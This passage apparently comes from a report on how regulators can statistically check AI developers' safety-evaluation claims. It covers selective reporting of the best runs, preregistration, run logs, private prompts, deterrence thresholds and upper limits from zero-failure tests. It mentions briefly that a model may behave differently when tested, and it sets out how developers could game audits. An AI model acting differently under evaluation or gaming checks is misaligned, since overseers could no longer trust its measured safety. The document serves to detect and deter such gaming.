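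When there was one large improvement, the betting test detected it with about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. An online false-discovery method missed it at the 1% level. But a paired test of fixed size did as well as the betting test for an improvement this large. The study also used only small models and three to five runs per setting. ZayxShawn guarantees the error rate only for each decision (the top row of the table).

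### Evidence from several releases

The regulator can carry evidence forward from one release to the next instead of dividing a false-alarm budget among separate decisions. If each release has a new report and a new re-run, the regulator can multiply the e-values from all the releases, because each new series of bets is fair given the past. A developer whose reports each give an e-value of 2 would never be flagged on a single release, but the product would reach 32 after five. Like other combined tests, this one wouldn't show which report is wrong.

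A developer could exploit the product by submitting honest reports first, which lower it and make a later false report harder to flag. If an honest re-run has four changes in each direction, its evidence is 0.32. After three such releases the product is 0.03, and the fourth report would need evidence of 631 for a flag. To prevent this, the regulator can divide its initial stake into twelve parts and start one with each release. Evidence of 240 from a single report is then always enough for a flag, whatever came before. The adaptive auditing study uses the same idea to allow for a late first failure.

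Small, innocent shifts also accumulate. If the regulator's grader is slightly stricter than the developer's, so that 70% of changed grades go from safe to harmful, eight changes per release typically multiply the evidence by about 1.8. The evidence against an honest developer would then reach 20 after about five releases, unless the regulator removed the shift or included a tolerance in every bet.

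### Reusing one suite

If the regulator uses the same suite for every release, the tests are linked in the same way as several checks on one suite. The developer may also learn from earlier results which figures the regulator checks and how large a difference it ignores, or it may train the next model on the prompts. Such training would lower both the reported rate and the rate in the regulator's re-run, so the report would be accurate about the suite but less informative about how the model behaves elsewhere.

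This learning doesn't cause false alarms, because an honest report is still no more likely than planned to fail a new re-run. It is more dangerous when the regulator uses an equivalence test to confirm reports, because a developer that fails can adjust its model or its report and try again until it passes by chance.

Feng and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which a developer keeps submitting updates for approval on the same test data. Even if the developer learns only whether each update passed, the next update can depend on that result. Over twelve rounds there are therefore 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible tests, and a Bonferroni correction would give each a significance level of only 0.0012%. Their methods recover some of the lost power by recycling the error budget and using the similarity between successive models.

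More detailed feedback would let the developer learn even more. Pocock advises some secrecy about interim results in clinical trials, because knowing them can change how investigators behave. A regulator should likewise keep the running evidence to itself until the test ends. If it flags a report and shows the developer the prompts that changed, it should replace those prompts before the next release. Both sides can run the replacements on each new model, which preserves the prompt-by-prompt comparison.

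## Selective reporting and what a passed check leaves open

A developer can mislead a regulator without publishing a single false number. It can run a suite ten times, publish the run with the fewest harmful answers, and leave out the other nine. The published figure comes from a real run of the stated model, so a recount of the stored outputs will confirm it. (The worked figures in this section are invented.)

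### The lowest of ten runs

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of 500 prompts on average, or 25 per run. Under the binomial model, the standard deviation is 4.9 answers. If the developer runs the suite ten times and publishes only the lowest result, that result will lie on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, assuming the runs are independent. The developer would then publish about 17.5 harmful answers, or 3.5%. Running the suite 100 times would lower the published rate only to about 2.6%.

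The developer gains less if the model answers most prompts the same way every time. With a standard deviation of 2 answers, as in the earlier pilot, the lowest of ten runs is only about 3 answers below the mean, or 0.6 percentage points.

A single re-run will rarely expose the selection. In the binomial case, the average gap between the re-run and the report is 7.5 answers, with a standard error of 6.9. Even if the regulator knows exactly how much runs vary, a test at the 5% level flags the report only about 25% of the time, and a test at the 0.5% level flags it about 4% of the time.

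With unlimited re-runs, the regulator would know the true average and could flag any report in the lowest 5% of possible single runs. If the developer ran the test ten times and reported the lowest result, the regulator would flag that report 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), because each run has a 5% chance of falling in that range.

A combined test is much more likely to detect selective reporting if the developer selects repeatedly. Suppose the suite has nine independent categories, and the developer publishes the lowest of ten results for each. Each comparison with a re-run has an average z-score of 1.09, and Stouffer's statistic averages about 3.3. At the 5% level, the regulator would flag this developer about 98% of the time. Nine releases with one selected figure each would provide the same evidence.

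But if the developer chooses one complete run because its total is lowest, the effect of that single choice is spread across all nine categories. Stouffer's statistic then averages only 1.09, and the combined test is no better than comparing the totals.

The regulator can also reduce the gain from selection by requiring developers to report the average of ten runs. A developer that secretly made 100 runs and published the best of ten such averages would gain about 0.5 points instead of 1.5.

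### Choosing among models

Companies have published selected results in public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let a few favoured companies test several models privately and submit only the final version's score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site showed that submitting several identical models can also bring an advantage, which can only be due to luck.

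If the variants really differ, the chosen model is probably safer than the average variant, and part of its advantage in failure rate will persist in a re-run. The rest is luck, and its size depends on how similar the variants are. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, choosing the best of ten gains only 1.54 × √(1 − ρ) standard deviations, because luck that all the variants share doesn't affect which one is chosen.

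Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden tries a claim could survive. Suppose a developer claims that its new model fails less often than the old one, with a p-value of 0.005. If the hidden tries were independent, the claim would remain significant at the 5% level with up to ten of them, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰ is 4.9%.

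A claim can remain supported after more tries if the tries are correlated. Yang and Chen use 27 variants as their reference case because Meta tested that many versions of Llama 4 before one release. Depending on the assumed correlation, 27 variants required the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

A tester can easily use the wrong correlation. In one family of related models, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions but 0.46 for the score used in the ranking. That score gave two benchmarks equal weight, but the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of the score's variance. For the best of ten variants, a correlation of 0.90 implies a gain of 0.49 standard deviations, while 0.46 implies 1.13. The correlation also depends on whether the tester treats questions or subjects as random. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single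 questions, the correlation for the score rose to 0.92.

Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model on a leaderboard was better than the next. Even before allowing for hidden variants, 391 of them lacked statistical support, so selection was often not the main problem.

### What published figures alone can reveal

P-hacking is the practice of choosing among results to get an impressive one. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, shows that some forms of it cannot be detected from the published test statistics, however many there are.

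Suppose each researcher in one group measures an effect twice and publishes the larger result. Each published number is the true effect plus the larger of two random errors. Suppose also that the true effects are normally distributed with the same spread as the errors. Now consider an honest group whose researchers measure once and publish the result. If their true effects happened to be distributed like the larger of two errors, their published numbers would have exactly the same distribution as the first group's, so no test of those numbers could distinguish the two groups.

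The same problem arises with the largest of k independent results if the true effects include a normally distributed component whose variance is at least 1 − 1/k times that of the errors. For the lowest of ten runs in the invented suite, this component would need a standard deviation of at least about 0.9 percentage points. True failure rates on different suites probably vary by more than that, though they may not include the normal component the proof requires. A table of selected results could therefore be indistinguishable from a table of honestly reported results for a safer model.

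Other forms of selection leave a trace. If researchers try again only when their first result isn't significant, the number of published results jumps at the significance threshold. Similarly, if AI developers repeated a test only when the failure rate exceeded an internal limit, too many published rates would fall just below that limit.

Detecting selective reporting takes a lot of data. Faridani's test found distortions in 19,155 results from 641 economics articles, but none in 17,680 results from large medical trials. If only a small share of researchers report selectively, no valid test is likely to detect it. Finding no distortion is therefore weak evidence of honesty, while a positive result shows that something beyond chance has distorted the figures.

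A re-run gives the regulator a separate measurement of the true rate, which these tests lack. If many re-runs average 5%, the regulator can no longer attribute a 3.5% rate in the developer's table to a safer model. An honest developer could still have obtained 3.5% by luck, so the regulator needs either several selected figures or more information about how the developer obtained them.

### Registering the run plan

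A developer registers a run plan by filing it with a public registry or the regulator before the first official run. The plan should state how many runs the developer will make, how it will combine their results, and which outputs it will exclude. The null hypothesis can then be more specific, for example that the reported figure is the average of the first five runs after registration. The regulator knows which variance to use, and lucky practice runs from before registration don't count.

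Some reporting standards already encourage preregistration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* covers whether an evaluation's designers registered their plans before building it. But according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require registration.

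*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how strict a registration can be. On 25 March 2026, its researchers filed their protocol and the rules for which future models would qualify, then tested six models released later. They could not have chosen the protocol to suit those models' results, because the models were not yet available.

Registration can fail if a developer files several plans and publishes only the result that looks best. The regulator should therefore require a result, or an explanation, for every registered plan. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends preserving null results. It also warns that developers may emphasise the defences they tested and not mention attacks they never ran.

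### Logging every run

With a complete log, the regulator can check for selective reporting by counting runs instead of calculating a probability. If the developer says it averaged five runs, the log should contain five runs with that average. The null hypothesis is that the reported figure is the stated summary of all the runs, and any difference between the figure and that summary contradicts it. If the developer openly reports the lowest of ten results, the report is accurate, but the regulator should compare that result with the lowest of ten re-runs.

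In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), each log records the version of the code that ran and whether anyone had changed it since the last saved version. A published list contains a hash of every log, so readers can detect later changes to the logs. These records are evidence that the researchers fixed their rules before they saw the results.

A hash can't show that a log is complete. *MemStrata* (2026) points out that hashes and signatures don't stop someone from inventing a run or choosing favourable results outside the harness. A developer could run the suite nine times on an unlogged machine, but this would help only if it could reproduce the best run in the official log, for instance by reusing the random seed. The regulator can prevent that by choosing the seed after registration. It could also compare the log with the developer's computing records.

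### Drawing prompts after the report

The regulator can have the developer report results for a pool of 5,000 prompts, then re-run a random sample of 500 instead of the whole suite. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate on the pool equals the reported rate, apart from chance variation in the developer's run. Because the regulator draws the sample at random itself, it doesn't have to assume that the chosen prompts are typical. The developer can't prepare for the re-run, because nobody knows which prompts it will contain.

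The developer could still publish the lowest of ten runs on the whole pool. But with ten times as many prompts, the binomial standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points, so choosing the lowest run would lower the reported rate by about 0.5 points instead of 1.5.

### Keeping some prompts private

The developer can't have reported results for private prompts, which it has never seen, so re-running the test on them does not directly test the reported figure. The regulator can instead test the null hypothesis that the model fails equally often on private prompts and on those the developer knows.

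Comparing a model's results on known and private prompts is fair only if the two sets come from a random split of a single pool. Otherwise, one set may be harder. On FrontierMath, for instance, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems Epoch AI had held back than on those OpenAI could see. If the split was random and the model still does much worse on the private prompts, the developer may have trained it on the known ones, though the developer's report could still be accurate.

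Private prompts also need secure storage. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a planned sealed format in which the developer can't read the expected answers but the testing software can verify them. The current version lacks this format, and its reports are unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit. Even with a sealed format, a developer that runs the model on its own machines may be able to record the prompts.

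The table summarises the four remedies.

| Remedy | Null hypothesis | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | The figure is the result of the registered runs, combined as planned | Make unregistered runs and present a lucky one as official |
| Complete log | The figure is exactly the stated summary of every run | Run the suite outside the logged harness |
| Random draw after the report | The failure rate on the whole pool is the reported one | Select among runs of the whole pool, or train on it |
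| Private prompts | The model fails equally often on known and private prompts | Misreport the known prompts, or learn the private ones if the regulator reuses them |

### When does misreporting pay?

These remedies make misreporting easier to detect, but the regulator also has to make it unprofitable. Suppose a developer gains V from a false figure if nobody detects it. If the regulator detects it, the developer loses the gain and a further amount L, such as a fine. With a detection probability of d, misreporting doesn't pay if:

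(1 − d)V − dL ≤ 0, or d ≥ V/(V + L)

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) derive the same condition for an AI trader that must justify its proposals to an AI risk manager, with extra terms for the effort of writing honest and misleading explanations. These terms cancel if both take the same effort. Their experiments used simulated agents, so they provide little evidence about how companies behave.

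The detection probability, d, is the probability that the regulator checks the figure multiplied by the power of the check. If V is €10 million and L is €30 million, d must be at least 25%. The regulator would then have to check about 34% of reports if the check has 74% power, and about 64% if it has 39% power. To deter a developer from publishing the lowest of ten runs, the regulator would have to check essentially every report, because a single re-run has only about 25% power. At a threshold of 0.5%, even checking every report would deter this selective reporting only if L were about 27 times V.

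Small fines have little effect. If the gain is $10 million and the fine is $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, the detection probability must be at least 91% to deter the developer. If the developer keeps its gain after detection, as in the earlier example of a €26 million fine, d must meet the stricter condition of being at least V/L, so no detection probability is enough when the fine is smaller than the gain.

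### The assumptions behind deterrence

The condition assumes that honest developers are never penalised. If an honest developer has a probability f of losing L anyway, honesty becomes less attractive, and the required detection probability rises to (V + fL)/(V + L). With f = 5%, it rises from 25% to 29% in the example. This is another reason to investigate a flag before imposing a fine. But an investigation may fail to prove misreporting that did occur, so the regulator should multiply d by the probability that it can prove it.

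Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse a similar problem in which applicants for benefits may lie about their circumstances. The regulator commits in advance to how often it will audit each kind of claim. In their model, the expected gain from lying is the value of the claim minus the audit probability times the penalty. If the penalty equals V + L, this gives the same condition as above.

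Das and colleagues' model implies that a regulator should audit valuable claims more often. If an applicant caught lying loses €40 million in total, deterring a false figure worth €10 million requires a 25% chance of detection, while deterring one worth €2 million requires only 5%. Das and colleagues also assume that applicants who are indifferent between honesty and lying may choose whichever is worse for the regulator, so the regulator should audit slightly more often than the formula requires.

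Some of their assumptions don't fit safety tests. Every audit in their model reveals the truth, while a re-run can miss a false figure or flag an accurate one. They prove that higher penalties can never make the regulator worse off, but that result doesn't carry over if honest developers sometimes have to pay them. The penalty also has to be at least as large as the developer's gain from misreporting, and the regulator may not know what a quick release is worth to the developer. Developers must also believe that the audits will happen, and they may doubt this if the regulator could run out of money.

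A different approach makes the developer bet on its own compliance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on its test results. A developer that breaks the rules should expect to get back no more than its fee, while one that complies should be able to find a profitable licence. The licence's value divided by the fee is an e-value against the null hypothesis that the developer is non-compliant. The idea builds on principal–agent hypothesis testing, which studies statistical tests whose subjects respond to rewards.

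Singh and colleagues prove that this works perfectly only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant (the set of non-compliant results must also include its limits). Many checklists fail this condition. Suppose a model may give harmful answers to at most 5% of prompts about weapons and 5% of those about fraud. One model has rates of 1% and 7%, and another has 7% and 1%. Both fail, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random has a rate of 4% on both topics, so it passes.

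The regulator could instead limit the average of the two rates. Mixing the models would then achieve nothing, but a developer could offset a high rate on weapons with a low one on fraud. The regulator could also ban all such mixtures, but this would exclude some companies that meet the original rules. This result concerns rules about model behavior rather than the accuracy of reports, but it matters to a regulator that wants to attach payments or penalties to verified figures.

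All of these models assume that someone weighs the expected gain against the expected loss. An employee who publishes a lucky run to please a manager may never make that calculation, and a developer that copies the wrong row into a table doesn't know it is misreporting. Penalties may make developers more careful, but the models don't predict by how much.

### Reproducible but uninformative results

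Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, re-ran four benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. R-Judge's main measure is the F1 score, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would therefore score 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.690, and a regulator who repeated the test would get exactly the same score every time. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

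A model can also look much safer on one safety benchmark than on another. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. But it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, and it scored among the lowest on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model that tries and fails scores the same as one that refuses.

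The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so these results don't contradict each other. A regulator therefore can't treat one reproduced score as a measure of safety in general. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

### What zero failures show

Suppose a developer reports no harmful answers on 300 prompts, and the regulator also finds none. The true rate may still be about 1%. If the model fails with probability p on each prompt and the answers are independent, the probability of no failures on n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

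p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

If a test of n prompts produces no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 prompts, the limit is 1.0%, or up to 10,000 harmful answers per million similar requests. If the regulator then tests 300 new prompts from the same population and also finds no harmful answers, the two results together lower the limit to 0.5%. If the regulator reuses the developer's prompts and the model usually repeats its answers, the second result adds very little information.

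The limit also assumes that the prompts aren't near-duplicates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each related group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts contain about as much information as 158 independent ones, so the limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

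Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Kaur argues that clean red-team results are informative about common failures but not about rare ones. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a test with 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. Getting below 5% takes 2,995 prompts if the failure rate is 0.1%, and almost 30,000 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. At a failure rate of 0.01%, it would find no failures 81% of the time.

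A single failure can be reassuring, depending on which failure rates are being compared. Suppose the regulator finds one failure on 520 prompts and wants to know whether the model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average, so the result favours 0.5%. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate.

When harm is rare, a skilled search can provide more evidence than a larger set of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The evaluator therefore needs to consider the success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones. Estimating the rate against unsafe models requires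 trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result of such a trial. A campaign of 100 connected prompts counts as one trial, not 100.

Kaur's calculations use assumed failure rates, because published estimates are scarce. They also apply only to prompts like those in the test. Prompts from two well-known benchmarks were over three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real questions from ordinary use, although those questions may not resemble real attacks.

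### Concluding that a capability is absent

A regulator that wants to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to reverse the null hypothesis, as in an equivalence test. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. They reject that assumption only if a success count as low as the one observed would then be unlikely. Their sequential version of the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They find that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds implied by the policy claims based on them.

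Corrections are also available for testing several capabilities at once. A regulator needs 299 trials without a success to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a model's success rate on one capability is below 1%. If it wants to draw separate conclusions about ten capabilities, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is falsely reassuring, a Bonferroni correction raises this to 528 trials for each.

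UK AISI considers evidence of inability a good argument for the safety of systems with low enough capabilities, but a less convincing one as results approach the threshold for danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious and concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a particular harmful capability. It adds that the worst behaviour found in a test is usually a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

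When a report passes, the regulator should therefore publish the suite, the settings and the number of runs it checked, along with an upper limit on the failure rate. If a re-run on 300 unrelated prompts produces no failures, for example, the regulator could state an upper limit of about 1% for prompts of the same kind, at 95% confidence.
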